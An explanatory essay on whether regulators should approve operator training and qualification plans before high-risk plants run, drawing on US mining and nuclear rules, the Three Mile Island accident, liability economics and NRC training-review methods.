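# Should regulators approve operator training and qualification plans before high-risk technologies are run?

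## What it means to approve a training plan before it is used

Even in a carefully designed reactor, refinery or underground mine, someone on shift can misread an alarm or open the wrong valve. Governments therefore regulate how companies prepare people for this work. Some regulators must approve a company's training plan before the company may use it. Others instead examine each person who has finished training, send inspectors once the plant is running, or let the courts deal with whatever goes wrong. The same choice now arises for the employees and contractors who monitor, test, authorise, pause or stop advanced AI systems inside the companies that develop them.

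### A new plant and its control-room crew

Suppose a company has just built a chemical plant on the edge of a town. The plant reacts a toxic liquid in a large vessel that needs constant cooling. If the cooling fails, pressure rises, and the people in the control room have perhaps fifteen minutes to stop the feed and start the emergency system before gas escapes beyond the site. The company is about to hire twenty people who have never run this process to staff that room around the clock.

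The plant is invented, but real plants of this kind have had deadly accidents. The preamble to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule for such plants, lists more than 2,000 deaths at Bhopal in India in 1984, 24 at a Phillips 66 plant in 1989 and 17 at an Arco plant in 1990.

The company's training manager writes a plan. Recruits will spend six weeks in a classroom and four on a simulator, take a written test, and then work two months of shifts beside experienced staff borrowed from another site. They will take a refresher every three years. The plan is decent but has one serious gap. The simulator sessions cover start-up, normal running and orderly shutdown, but none covers a cooling failure in which a broken gauge gives a normal reading. Neither the manager nor the company's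 engineers have noticed, so all twenty recruits will be unprepared for that emergency.

Should the company be free to start training under this plan on Monday, or should it need a regulator's agreement first?

### Operators, plans, qualifications and licences

An operator is a person whose actions or decisions control a hazardous system while it runs. The twenty recruits will be operators. Their employer is the company, or the licensee if it holds a state licence to run the facility. Lawmakers use "operator" for both the individual and the company. In the US nuclear rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), an operator is an individual with a licence to handle a facility's controls. In the Code's rules for underground mines, the operator is the owner, lessee or other party that runs the mine. The chemical accident rule of the US Environmental Protection Agency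 (EPA), which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reprints in *Training*, uses both senses in one sentence: the "owner or operator shall ensure that operators are trained".

A training plan is the company's written programme for teaching, testing and refreshing the people in a given job. Qualification is the company's formal finding that a named person may do a given job unsupervised. When a recruit at the plant has passed the test and finished her two months of accompanied shifts, and her manager signs the form, she is qualified without any official having been involved. US law on chemical plants works the same way. OSHA explains in its training guidance that the employer has to verify that employees understood their training.

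An operator licence is a separate permission that the state gives to an individual, usually after an examination. If the law required a licence at the plant, the recruit would still need her manager's signature, and would then have to satisfy an examiner from outside the company.

A regulator who approves a training plan judges a document rather than a person, and can do so before the company has hired anybody. Any fault he finds in the plan would affect the preparation of everyone who goes through the programme. He cannot tell from the document whether the instructors will teach it well, or whether a given recruit will freeze when the alarms start. An examiner can learn something about the recruit, but only after the company has spent months training her, and only on the matters that the examination covers. If neither the plan nor the examiner's simulator test covers a broken gauge, every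 recruit may pass without knowing how to handle one. A recruit may also pass despite a poor plan, because she learned the missing skill in an earlier job.

Governments often check both the training and the person, and sometimes accept one check in place of the other. US nuclear regulators, for example, set each applicant a written examination and an operating test, and may accept completion of an approved training programme in place of a detailed account of the applicant's courses. At US plants that burn municipal waste, control-room operators must take a course approved by the EPA or the state, but the rule exempts some operators whom the American Society of Mechanical Engineers has fully certified (reprinted in J. J. Keller, 2023).

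### Where the state can step in

Training plan requirements are a form of regulation in which the state orders a company to plan for a hazard but leaves most of the content to the company. The article *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) gave this approach its name. OSHA adopted it for chemical plants after a special inspection programme in the 1980s persuaded the agency that detailed specifications tend to freeze technology, and that it would do better to regulate how companies manage their processes. *Management-Based Regulation* distinguishes three ways a regulator can handle the plans it requires: approve every plan in advance, keep plans on file without approving them, or check them later, during an inspection or after an accident. Examiners, courts and other bodies besides the regulator can also act on training, which adds to these options.

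| Form of control | Who decides | When | What happens if the plan is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The regulator, whose consent is binding | Before the company uses the plan | The regulator withholds consent, and the company may not use the plan until it has mended it |
| Advisory review | The company, after hearing the regulator's comments | Before the company uses the plan | The regulator points out the fault; the company may correct it or go ahead regardless |
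| Approval on filing | The company at first, the regulator on later review | The company may start on the day it submits the plan | Training continues under the poor plan until the regulator finds the fault and demands changes |
| Accreditation | A body other than the regulator, often one that the industry set up | Before or during use, depending on the scheme | The body refuses or withdraws accreditation; how much that hurts depends on whether the law or the industry insists on it |
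| Individual examination | An examiner acting for the state, one person at a time | After training, before the person works unsupervised | Candidates fail if the examination covers what the plan left out; the plan itself may stay in use |
| Inspection afterwards | An inspector | While the plan is in use, on a schedule or after an event | The inspector orders changes or seeks a penalty; people who have already trained may have to train again |
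| Liability after harm | A court | After an accident | The company pays damages, provided that the victims sue and win and the company has the money |

Underground mining in the United States is a full example of prior approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training plans; time of submission; where filed*, a company must have an approved plan before it opens a new mine, though most of the approval process is negotiation. The company files the plan with a district manager of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). The plan lists the instructors, the teaching methods, the timetable, the tasks that miners will learn and how the company will check whether the training for those tasks worked. Two weeks before filing, the company gives a copy to the miners' representative, who may send comments to the district manager. The manager then has 60 days to tell the company in writing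 that the plan is approved or what stage the review has reached. If the manager rejects the plan, he must list its deficiencies, say how to fix them and set a deadline, and the company may discuss the required changes or propose others. He can approve some parts of the plan and withhold approval of the rest. Later changes to the plan also need his approval.

Approval can also mean much less. At sand, gravel and surface stone mines, which MSHA regulates under separate rules, a plan counts as approved as soon as it contains five pieces of information. A Massachusetts state page, *MSHA's training plan requirements*, lists them: the identity of the company and the mine, the person responsible for training, a general description of the methods, materials and subjects with approximate times, the names of the trainers and what each is competent to teach, and the procedure for judging whether the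 training worked. No official has to read the plan unless the company submits it voluntarily or the miners ask for a review, so in practice the regulator acts only when an inspector visits. US railways fall between the two kinds of mine. Under the Federal Railroad Administration's *Training, Qualification, and Oversight for Safety-Related Railroad Employees* (2026), a company may use its programme as soon as it files it, and has 90 days to correct any faults the agency later reports.

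If the invented chemical plant were in the United States, it would fall mainly in the row for inspection afterwards. Before the company first brings in the dangerous chemicals, it must carry out a safety review and confirm that every employee who will run the process has completed training. J. J. Keller's *Pre-startup review* reprints the EPA rule that requires this. The company makes this check before use itself, and if it has overlooked the broken gauge in its plan, it will probably overlook it again in its review. Federal and state officials may inspect without warning once the plant is covered, but it might be years after the first crew learned from the simulator timetable before any outsider reads it.

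Under accreditation, a third party reviews the training plan instead of the regulator. The third party may know the industry better than a government office does, but a new problem arises when the company chooses and pays it. *Management-Based Regulation* points out that private certifiers probably have some incentive to please their clients with softer enforcement, so the regulator has to watch the certifier as well as the company.

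Liability is the only form in the table under which nobody has to look at the plan until someone is hurt. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Shavell (1984) gave four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. In his formal model from the same year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, because the regulator knows too little about the risk and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. He concluded that using both is generally better, and combining other forms in the table may well be better too. A state that approves plans can still inspect,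 examine and leave room for lawsuits.

### Consent and advice are different proposals

People who say that a regulator should "review" training plans before use may mean either prior approval or advisory review, the first two rows. If an understaffed regulator takes five months to answer, a finished plant must stand idle for that time under prior approval, whereas under advisory review the company decides how long to wait before starting.

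A veto also changes what can go wrong. The reviewer may hold up a sound plan because it is unfamiliar, or insist on a change that makes it worse, and the company has to comply or appeal. If the reviewer has no veto, the company may go ahead even when the reviewer is right about the broken gauge.

Regulators could provide much of what people hope for from early review without the power to veto a plan. *Management-Based Regulation* describes the regulator as a possible "quasi-consultant" that has seen the same management problems at many companies and can share its expertise with the next one. An official who has read forty simulator timetables might quickly spot a missing session. The article suggests a preapproval requirement as one way to involve the regulator early enough to help. But the official could give the same help in a non-binding letter, and the company would have some reason to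 read it carefully if he could also inspect the plant later.

Evidence that reviewers notice real faults supports both proposals. The case for the veto also requires showing that companies would often ignore good advice, or would take it seriously only from someone who could refuse them approval.

### The argument for prior approval

The case for requiring a regulator's consent rests on four premises.

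1. Operators' actions can cause or prevent a catastrophe.
2. Companies left alone train their operators less than the public interest warrants.
3. A reviewer can find serious faults in a training plan before the company uses it.
4. Finding them then is worth the cost, compared with acting later.

The first premise is a claim about people, and a long list of terrible accidents does not establish it. If an automatic system at the plant cut off the feed regardless of what the crew did, a release might still be deadly, but better crew training would do little to prevent one.

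The second rests on a standard point in economics, that a company tends to spend too little on preventing harm that falls on others. In an invented example, extra simulator sessions at the plant cost $200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a major release, which would do $1 billion of damage, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The sessions prevent $500,000 of expected damage each year, so they are well worth buying. But if the company could never pay more than $300 million before going bankrupt, its own expected saving is only $150,000 a year, less than the sessions cost, so it will not buy them if it considers only its own finances.

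The third premise is that serious faults show up on paper often enough, and that reviewers are good enough at spotting them. A reviewer who knows to look for the missing simulator session can find it by reading the timetable, but can't tell from the plan that an instructor is bored.

The fourth is a comparison between the drawbacks of early review and those of waiting. Early review takes up officials' time, delays plants whose plans were sound, and sometimes produces a wrong refusal. *Management-Based Regulation* notes that it doesn't replace later inspections, so it adds to the total burden. In the article's example, Canada approves fish processors' food safety plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration checks them afterwards, apparently because it has too little money to do otherwise. If regulators wait, a faulty plan stays in use until somebody catches it, which may be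 only after an accident, and the company may then have to retrain whole crews.

Someone who accepts only the first two premises has a reason to regulate training somehow, but could accept any of the options in the table. The third premise adds a reason to look at plans early. The case for prior approval depends on the fourth, which requires comparing approval with early advice as well as with later inspection. If the company would add the broken-gauge session after a phone call from the regulator, the power to keep the plant closed only adds delay in this case.

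## Why companies' own training might not be enough

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is the best-documented test of whether operators can cause or prevent a catastrophe. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had trained its crew to the standard that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required. During the accident, the crew turned down the emergency water supply that would have saved the reactor.

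### The night shift at Three Mile Island

A reactor of this kind heats water that circulates through its core under high pressure, which keeps the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds both water and steam, steadies the pressure, and a relief valve at its top opens if the pressure gets too high. The reactor vessel had no water level gauge, so the crew judged how much water the whole system held from the level in the pressuriser.

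At about four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Too little heat was being carried away, so the pressure rose. Within seconds the relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell again, but it stuck open and cooling water began to pour out through it. The valve's light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. It meant only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped, and no instrument on the panel showed the valve's actual position.

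Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure set off the emergency pumps, which began pumping about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators now had two readings that seemed to conflict, with the pressure falling while the water level in the pressuriser rose. Their instructors had taught them that a rising level meant the system was filling, and had warned them above all against letting the pressuriser fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. Nobody had taught them that a leak at the top of the pressuriser produces the same readings. As the pressure drops, water elsewhere in the system boils, and the steam pushes the remaining water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge rises even as the system empties. About four and a half minutes into the accident, the operators shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow from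 the other to a small fraction of its earlier rate.

There were other signs of the leak. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valves there had been leaking for weeks and the crew had got used to high readings. The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were on the back of the control panel. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Soon after five o'clock, the main circulation pumps began to shake because they were moving a mixture of water and steam, so the operators switched them off to protect them. The top of the core came out of the water and overheated. At 6:22, with a supervisor from the next shift now in the room, the crew closed a backup valve and ended the leak. By then, about a third of the cooling water had escaped. Engineers who looked inside the vessel years later found that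 roughly half the core had melted.

By then, a commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny had reported to President Carter. The commission concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the accident would have been minor if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on. It judged the operators' training adequate for normal running but greatly deficient for a serious accident. The simulator they had practised on, at the reactor's manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox, could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure.

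The Commission found that Metropolitan Edison's training programme met the NRC's standard and that its candidates had scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing examinations. But a candidate could fail the part on emergency procedures and still pass on his average mark. The NRC also set no qualifications for instructors and did not regularly examine training programmes in depth. The Commission recommended that operators be required to graduate from training institutions accredited by the regulator.

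### How much of it was the operators?

Even if this account is accurate, the operators may not have been the main problem. A light that showed the valve's real position would have cost very little, and the NRC ordered plants to install such an indicator afterwards. *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, compared eight investigations of the accident. Most of the investigators blamed a combination of failed equipment, poor design, inadequate procedures and inadequate training. If they were right, training was one weakness among several, and a regulator with a limited budget might have done more good by checking the control panel.

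The crew had also gone without a warning that other people possessed. In September 1977 a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also saw the pressuriser fill and also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after some twenty minutes, and since the reactor had been running at a small fraction of its power, it came to no harm. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote in an internal memorandum, more than a year before Three Mile Island, that the same mistake at full power might well damage the fuel, and he urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. It did not send them in time. (Investigators of the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner would later ask much the same about what a manufacturer had told pilots.)

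These facts weaken the case for blaming the crew, but they weaken the premise much less. The misleading light and the unsent letter mattered because they left the operators with a wrong belief, and the operators acted on it using controls that could override a working safety system. A crew that had seen the two readings together on a simulator might have left the pumps alone despite the light. The Davis-Besse operators had much the same wrong idea about the pressuriser, but they recovered because somebody worked out where the water was going. The facts show that better training was one of several ways to prevent the accident, and perhaps not the cheapest.

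A more radical objection is that plants should be designed so that a tired operator can't wreck them. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started automatically, and if the design had prevented the crew from throttling them for the first half hour, the core would very probably have survived. Some later reactors go further and are designed to need no operator action for days. Where engineers can do this, it is better than training because the protection doesn't depend on retraining operators every three years.

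But the same accident shows the difficulty of leaving people out. No automatic system closed the backup valve, so the leak continued until a person thought to close it. Designers who lock operators out of the controls must foresee every case in which the operators would be right and the automatic system wrong, and the designers of Unit 2 had not foreseen a relief valve that stuck open while its indicator light went out. So the premise is true of systems in which people can still override the automatic protection, or in which only people can do what it doesn't. What better training could achieve depends on how much of the danger operators can control, and this has to be established plant by plant.

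It is also debatable whether Three Mile Island was a catastrophe. The containment building held, little radiation escaped, and the Kemeny Commission expected few or no extra cancers. Most of the loss fell on the company's owners, who had put the reactor into commercial service three months before the accident. They then faced a clean-up that took until the 1990s and cost about $1 billion. This is a problem for the second premise, and it raises the question of why a company that stood to lose so much from bad training did not train its people better.

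### What a company stands to lose

One possible reason is that even a large loss to the company may be much smaller than the loss to everybody else. Shavell expressed this as a formula. Let x be what a company spends on care (here, on training), p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if it happens. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as low as possible, which means spending on care until the last dollar spent prevents just one dollar of expected harm. A company that answers only to the courts will pay damages only if somebody sues it, with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller). Whenever q is less than one, or y is less than h, the company acts as if the expected harm were smaller than it is, and takes too little care.

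The chemical plant's extra simulator sessions were a small example of this. In a larger example, also invented, a company with $5 billion to lose runs a facility where an accident would do $50 billion of harm. A better training programme would cost $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the accident from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. It would save society an expected $50 million a year but the company only $5 million, even if the victims were certain to sue and win, so the company does not adopt it. The company would pay for the programme on its own account only if it had more than $10 billion at stake. If the victims had only an even chance of winning, the company's expected saving would fall to $2.5 million.

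Shavell observes that even a large firm can often do harm that is great in relation to its assets. In the American nuclear industry, the law widened the gap between the harm a company could do and what it could be made to pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what victims could recover from the whole industry after one accident, and in 1979 the cap was $560 million. Companies are most likely to escape being sued when harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly over many people, as with pollution and health risks. For example, someone who develops cancer fifteen years after a release of radiation will have trouble proving that the radiation caused it.

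Of Shavell's other two considerations, administrative cost favours the courts, which mostly act only after someone has been harmed, whereas a regulator has to pay people to read the plans of companies that would never have had an accident. The other is knowledge, where the company usually has the advantage because it understands its own plant better than an official does. In the basic version of the model, the regulator cannot tell one company's risk from another's and sets a single standard to suit the average. If three plants could do harm of $10 billion, $50 billion and $90 billion, the standard fits the middle one, so the first spends too much on care and the third too little. Reading each company's plan separately might reduce this problem, since the reviewer learns something about the individual plant, although most of that information will have come from the company.

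Sometimes, though, the regulator knows something that the company does not. Shavell extends the model to cover this case, with one part of the harm known only to the company and another only to the regulator. A company with limited assets already takes too little care, and it takes even less if it underestimates the danger. A standard based on the regulator's knowledge can correct that error. This explanation fits Three Mile Island much better than limited assets do. Metropolitan Edison had plenty of reason to protect its new reactor, but it did not know that the pressuriser could be full while the core was emptying, and the people who did know had failed to pass it on.

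The Three Mile Island accident is good evidence that a company can train its operators too little without intending to save money at the public's expense. But it doesn't show that a regulator would have required more training. GAO reports that the NRC had known for some time about many of the deficiencies behind the accident but, given its strategy for regulating safety, had not thought most of them important. If an NRC official had reviewed Metropolitan Edison's training plan in 1978, they would probably have approved it.

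Shavell's argument is also limited because it concerns care in general, of which training is only one kind, and compares the courts with a standard that the company must meet. It gives no estimate of how far real companies fall short. He concludes more broadly that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be under direct control in important ways. An inspector with the power to fine would be one such control.

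In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that regulation can be useful because courts make errors, a departure from the standard view that private contracts and good liability rules leave little for regulators to do. A careful company can still lose in court, and that risk may keep useful firms from starting up or trying anything new. They propose that the state gather information about companies beforehand, use it to set standards, and in some situations protect companies that comply from being sued. Under Shavell's scheme, companies would have to meet the standard and would still be liable, which would give the more dangerous ones a reason to exceed the minimum.

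If approval of a training plan protected the company from liability, the company would lose its legal reason to teach anything the reviewer had not asked for. But liability gives a company that reason only if it has enough to lose. Shavell shows that when companies' assets or their chance of being sued are low enough, adding liability to regulation gains nothing, because no company will go beyond the standard for fear of the courts. The hypothetical company with $5 billion at stake in a $50 billion accident is in that position, so how well companies like it train their operators depends almost entirely on how good the standard is.

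### Hostages and insurers

The example so far counts only the company's loss of its own assets. In practice, other companies in its industry and its insurers may also have an interest in how well it trains. Suppose that the invented company is one of twenty in its industry, and that an accident at any of them would frighten the public so badly that each of the others lost $2 billion of business. The better training programme now saves the other nineteen an expected $38 million a year. Adding the company's own $5 million brings the total to $43 million, so the industry as a whole would gain from the $10 million programme even though the company alone would lose money on it.

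The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, one company's plant, threatened the future of every American nuclear power company. Within the year the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and later began accrediting their training. *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes a poor safety record before the accident and a complete transformation of standards, operation and management after it, in which INPO became a major force. Rees calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation" and takes it as proof that self-regulation can be remarkably effective, contrary to the usual opinion.

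His case matters because it shows that the under-investment shown in the arithmetic above is not inevitable. Companies with a shared reputation can build an institution that makes each of them answer to the rest, and they can do it quickly when they are frightened enough. They may also be franker with an industry body than with a government inspector. But it is impossible to tell from the history of one industry how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because there was no American nuclear industry without a strong regulator to compare it with. The NRC changed its own rules after the accident, on control rooms and emergency procedures as well as on staff, and every company that let INPO in also knew that the NRC could shut its plant.

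Nuclear companies also seem to have acted on their shared fate only after an accident made it vivid. When the valve stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977, an accident at one company's plant could already harm the others, and any of them could have seen that a meltdown in Pennsylvania would hurt business in Ohio. Yet the warning from Davis-Besse did not reach the people who needed it. Acting only after an accident is too late for a hazard that might kill thousands the first time.

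Not everyone agrees that peer pressure within the industry worked. The journalist Tom Henry quotes Gregory Jaczko, who chaired the NRC at the time of the 2011 Fukushima accident, as saying that the industry "relies too much on controlling its own regulation". Jaczko came to believe that a catastrophe would follow somewhere. He had seen the system from the inside, but this is one man's judgement, and it concerns nuclear power in general rather than training. The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, provides more specific evidence that peer pressure was not always enough. In March 1987, more than seven years after INPO was founded, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

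Insurers could in principle close the gap without a regulator or a prior scare. If the hypothetical company had to carry insurance for the full $50 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year with the old training and $50 million with the new. The company would spend $10 million on better training to save $50 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can tell good training from bad, since charging the same premium for both would remove the saving. The law must also require full cover, because a company with $5 billion to lose has little reason to buy $50 billion of protection when most of it would be for other people. An insurer that sold such cover would want to review the training plan before the plant opened and might refuse to insure the company until it improved the plan, which would amount to prior approval by a private firm.

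The nuclear companies' own arrangements were a partial solution. After Three Mile Island they expanded their mutual insurance, but it pays mainly for damage to the plant and for replacement power, so it protects the company more than its neighbours. Since 1975 US law had also required all reactor owners to contribute if one of them had an accident too large for its ordinary insurance, so each had a direct financial interest in how the others ran their plants.

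Most American electricity companies in the 1980s did not compete, which made it easier to admit training mistakes to one another. Each company usually sold power in its own territory, so its managers lost no customers by telling a colleague in another state what had gone wrong. Where companies are rivals, a manager who shares a mistake may give a competitor an advantage, and a demand from the rest of the industry for more training may look like an attempt to slow a competitor down.

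## How a reviewer judges a training plan

Reviewers need a common standard for judging training plans. Without one, two reviewers might disagree about the same plan, and the company could not know in advance what would satisfy either of them. US nuclear regulators use a method called the systems approach to training, in which the company bases training on an analysis of the job and revises it according to how trained people perform. The reviewer checks whether the company followed this method properly, but largely leaves it to the company to decide how many weeks recruits spend in a classroom.

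The Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood in July 2026, defines the method by five elements:

1. The company systematically analyses the jobs that people will do.
2. It derives learning objectives from the analysis, which describe what trainees should be able to do afterwards.
3. It designs and delivers the training to meet those objectives.
4. It tests during training whether trainees have mastered the objectives.
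5. It evaluates and revises the training according to how trained people perform at work.

The NRC's draft *Training Review Criteria and Procedures* explains in detail how officials should check each element. The agency issued the draft for comment in July 2026 as a revision of its 1993 edition. It is guidance for NRC staff and creates no new duties for companies.

### One task, from analysis to revision

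Suppose a company is preparing to open a reactor of the same general type as the one at Three Mile Island, and its operators must be able to recognise when a relief valve has stuck open. The steps below follow the NRC's method, but the ratings and time limits are invented.

The company starts by listing every task in the job. The NRC expects working operators, supervisors, technical experts and training staff to do this together, because it doubts that even an expert can analyse a complex job alone. Each task should have one verb, one object, a clear beginning and end, and an observable result. For example, "identify a stuck-open relief valve" is one task, and closing the backup valve behind it is another.

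The relief valve normally opens and shuts automatically, so a company that listed only the switches its operators use would leave this task out. The NRC warns of a similar problem at newer reactors, where operators spend less time working the controls and more time supervising automated systems. It advises companies to analyse what operators have to notice and work out, as well as what they do with their hands. It also advises against borrowing task lists from earlier reactor designs, because those lists may include tasks that don't exist at the new plant.

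The company then decides which tasks need formal training. The traditional way is to rate each one for difficulty, importance and frequency. This table uses the NRC's sample scales, with invented ratings for the valve and for a routine job, starting a feedwater pump.

| | Lowest rating (1) | Highest rating (5) | Stuck relief valve | Starting a pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Very easy | Extremely difficult | 4 | 3 |
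| Importance | Mistakes have negligible consequences | Mistakes have extremely severe consequences | 5 | 3 |
| Frequency | Less than once a year | More than once a week | 1 | 5 |

Adding up the ratings would be a bad way to set training priorities, because it would put the pump, with 11, ahead of the valve, with 10. Operators who start a pump every few days get plenty of practice at work, but an operator might never face a stuck relief valve in a whole career, so its rarity is a reason to train for it more. The NRC offers a flowchart as an example but lets companies use other criteria, provided they choose them objectively and apply them consistently. A reviewer therefore has to check how the company combined its ratings as well as the ratings themselves.

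A task may need no formal training, initial training only, initial training and refreshers, or special training later. The valve task needs refreshers. The company next identifies the conditions in which the task arises, its steps, the standard of success, and the knowledge and skills it requires. For example, operators need to know why the water level in the pressuriser can rise during a leak and what each indicator on the panel actually measures. The company builds the lessons on this analysis, so if it omits either point here, it will probably omit it from the lessons too.

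A learning objective states an action, the conditions in which the trainee performs it, and a standard for judging it. For example, the company might write that the trainee must identify a stuck-open relief valve within five minutes, using instruments other than the panel light, when the reactor is at full power and the light shows the valve shut. Without the condition about the light, the company could meet its objective by teaching operators to look at the light.

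Smaller objectives support the main one. One could be an example from the NRC, in which the trainee uses a chart of steam properties to work out the state of the steam in the pipe behind a leaking pressuriser relief valve. The lesson plan should name the concepts to cover and include worked examples. The NRC would not accept a plan that only told the instructor to show the chart and discuss some situations, because one instructor might explain the point well and another hardly mention it.

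Trainees need a simulator to practise the whole diagnosis. The instructor's guide for the session should list the readings trainees ought to notice, the correct response, the standard for judging their performance and the feedback to give. The simulator must also be able to show pressure falling while the water level rises, which the one used to train the Three Mile Island crew could not do.

Each test should be as demanding as the training objective it measures. A trainee who can describe a relief valve on paper may still be unable to tell when one has stuck. The NRC wants companies to test practical skills by having each trainee perform the task individually, so that a weak operator doesn't pass because a colleague noticed the stuck valve.

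Written examinations leave more room for gaps. The NRC accepts a pass mark of 80 per cent and typically considers an examination adequate if it covers about 80 per cent of the objectives. With one question on each objective covered, a trainee could pass by showing mastery of only 64 per cent of all the objectives. The NRC tells companies to consider safety when they choose what to examine, which ought to keep the objectives that matter most for safety in the examination. Trainees who fail must study what they missed and sit a new examination. A qualified operator who fails a refresher should stop doing the related work until he passes.

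Once operators are working, the company checks whether the training helped. The NRC suggests reviewing new operators' performance six to twelve months after the course, through interviews, supervisors' ratings and observation at work. The company should also revisit its analysis when it changes the plant or learns of an event elsewhere. Under this method, every company with a similar reactor would have reviewed its task list after learning of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977.

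If operators have performed badly, the company should first check whether training would fix the problem, because the cause may be a bad procedure or faulty equipment, such as a misleading panel light.

### A score for presence and a score for quality

NRC reviewers divide the method into about two dozen parts and give each part two marks of 0 or 1. The first, which the NRC calls quantitative, shows whether the company has done that part. For the choice of tasks, for instance, the reviewer looks for an approved procedure, a written job analysis, evidence that both trainers and working operators took part, a table matching tasks to training, and records of approval. The second, qualitative mark shows whether the work is clear, relevant and accurate enough. A part earns an overall 1 only if both marks are 1.

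The NRC illustrates the difference between presence and quality with a job analysis. A reviewer finds documents proving that the company did the analysis, so he scores it 1 for presence. He then notices that the company recorded a task as needing no training, although its own analysis shows that it does. Trainees would not learn something their job requires, so he scores it 0 for quality. If that task were identifying a stuck relief valve, a reviewer who checked only for presence would have passed a plan that didn't teach operators to identify one.

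This fault is fairly easy to catch, because the reviewer only has to compare two of the company's documents. An omitted task that the company never thought of is much harder to catch, because the documents will agree with each other and both be wrong. The NRC acknowledges that even experts can struggle to see what is missing from a task analysis, and it would rather companies include too much detail at first and cut it later.

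Reviewers can also compare the plan with lists of what operators ought to know. One NRC list contains sixteen conditions that licensed operators should be able to diagnose and control, including loss of coolant, loss of electrical power and the failure of an automatic control system. A reviewer using this list would quickly spot a plan that had nothing on loss of coolant. But if the plan covered burst pipes thoroughly and never mentioned a relief valve that sticks open while its light shows it shut, the reviewer would have to remember the Three Mile Island accident, or imagine that failure, to notice the gap.

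The marks are also crude, because a company that drops the stuck-valve task gets the same 0 as one that drops a minor paperwork task. The summary sheet has no weights, no total and no pass mark. Leaving the final decision to judgement makes sense, because a plan with twenty-three sound parts and no emergency training should not pass on its total score. But two reviewers could give identical marks and reach opposite decisions, and the NRC gives no figures on how often its reviewers agree.

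### Reading the whole plan or following one task

For a new training programme, the NRC generally expects a full review, in which officials check every part of the method and confirm that each phase builds on the one before. They may ask for the task list, the ratings, the learning objectives, the lesson plans, the examinations and the procedures for revising all of these. A full review is the best way to find anything the company has skipped altogether. But a reviewer with several hundred tasks to check may look at each document separately and fail to notice that one doesn't follow from another.

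A reviewer can find such breaks by taking a "vertical slice", which means following one task through every phase. For the relief valve, he would read the ratings and the task analysis, check that the objective includes the misleading light, and then see whether the lesson plan and simulator guide teach operators to cope with it. He might discover that the person who wrote the simulator guide had assumed a working light, even though the guide and the objective would each look good when read alone. He can also work backwards by sitting in on a simulator session and then asking for the analysis that justified it.

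The slice reveals little about the tasks the reviewer didn't pick. Suppose a programme contains 400 tasks, and ten of them have a break somewhere between analysis and test. A reviewer who follows twenty tasks chosen at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one task has a break, the chance is 5 per cent. He can improve on this by choosing tasks where a mistake would matter most. If he takes all twenty from a group of forty emergency tasks, and the single break is in that group, his chance of finding it rises to 50 per cent. The NRC lists emergency and abnormal operations among the possible bases for choosing a sample, and it encourages its staff to use the full review, the slice or both.

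Before a plan is in use, however, the reviewer can complete only part of this check. Once training is under way, he can confirm from course records that the company delivered it as often as its analysis required, and read the evaluations that followed. He can also watch classes and ask newly qualified operators and their supervisors whether the training prepared them for the job. A company that hasn't taught its first class has no attendance records or graduates, so he can examine only its analysis, design and teaching materials, and its planned procedures for delivering and revising the training.

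### What a reviewer can know before the training is used

Reviewers who mark a programme for quality are judging what the NRC calls its validity, meaning its ability to achieve what the organisation needs from it. The agency distinguishes three kinds of validity and applies the terms to whole training programmes, though psychologists use them mainly for tests.

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a programme develops and measures the knowledge and skills that the job requires. A course that drilled operators in reading the relief valve's light, and then tested them on speed, would have poor construct validity, because the job requires them to realise that the light may be misleading.

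*Content validity* is the extent to which a programme covers all the relevant parts of its subject. A course might rightly aim to teach operators to diagnose a stuck valve, but have poor content validity because it never explains why the water level rises.

*Criterion validity* is how well performance in training predicts performance on the job. The course has it if operators who do better in the simulator are also better at finding stuck valves in the plant.

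A reviewer can check construct and content validity before the first class begins by comparing the job analysis with the objectives, the objectives with the lessons, and the lessons with the tests. But a plan that passes these checks may still teach operators to do the wrong thing if the reviewer and the company share a mistaken idea of how the pressuriser behaves.

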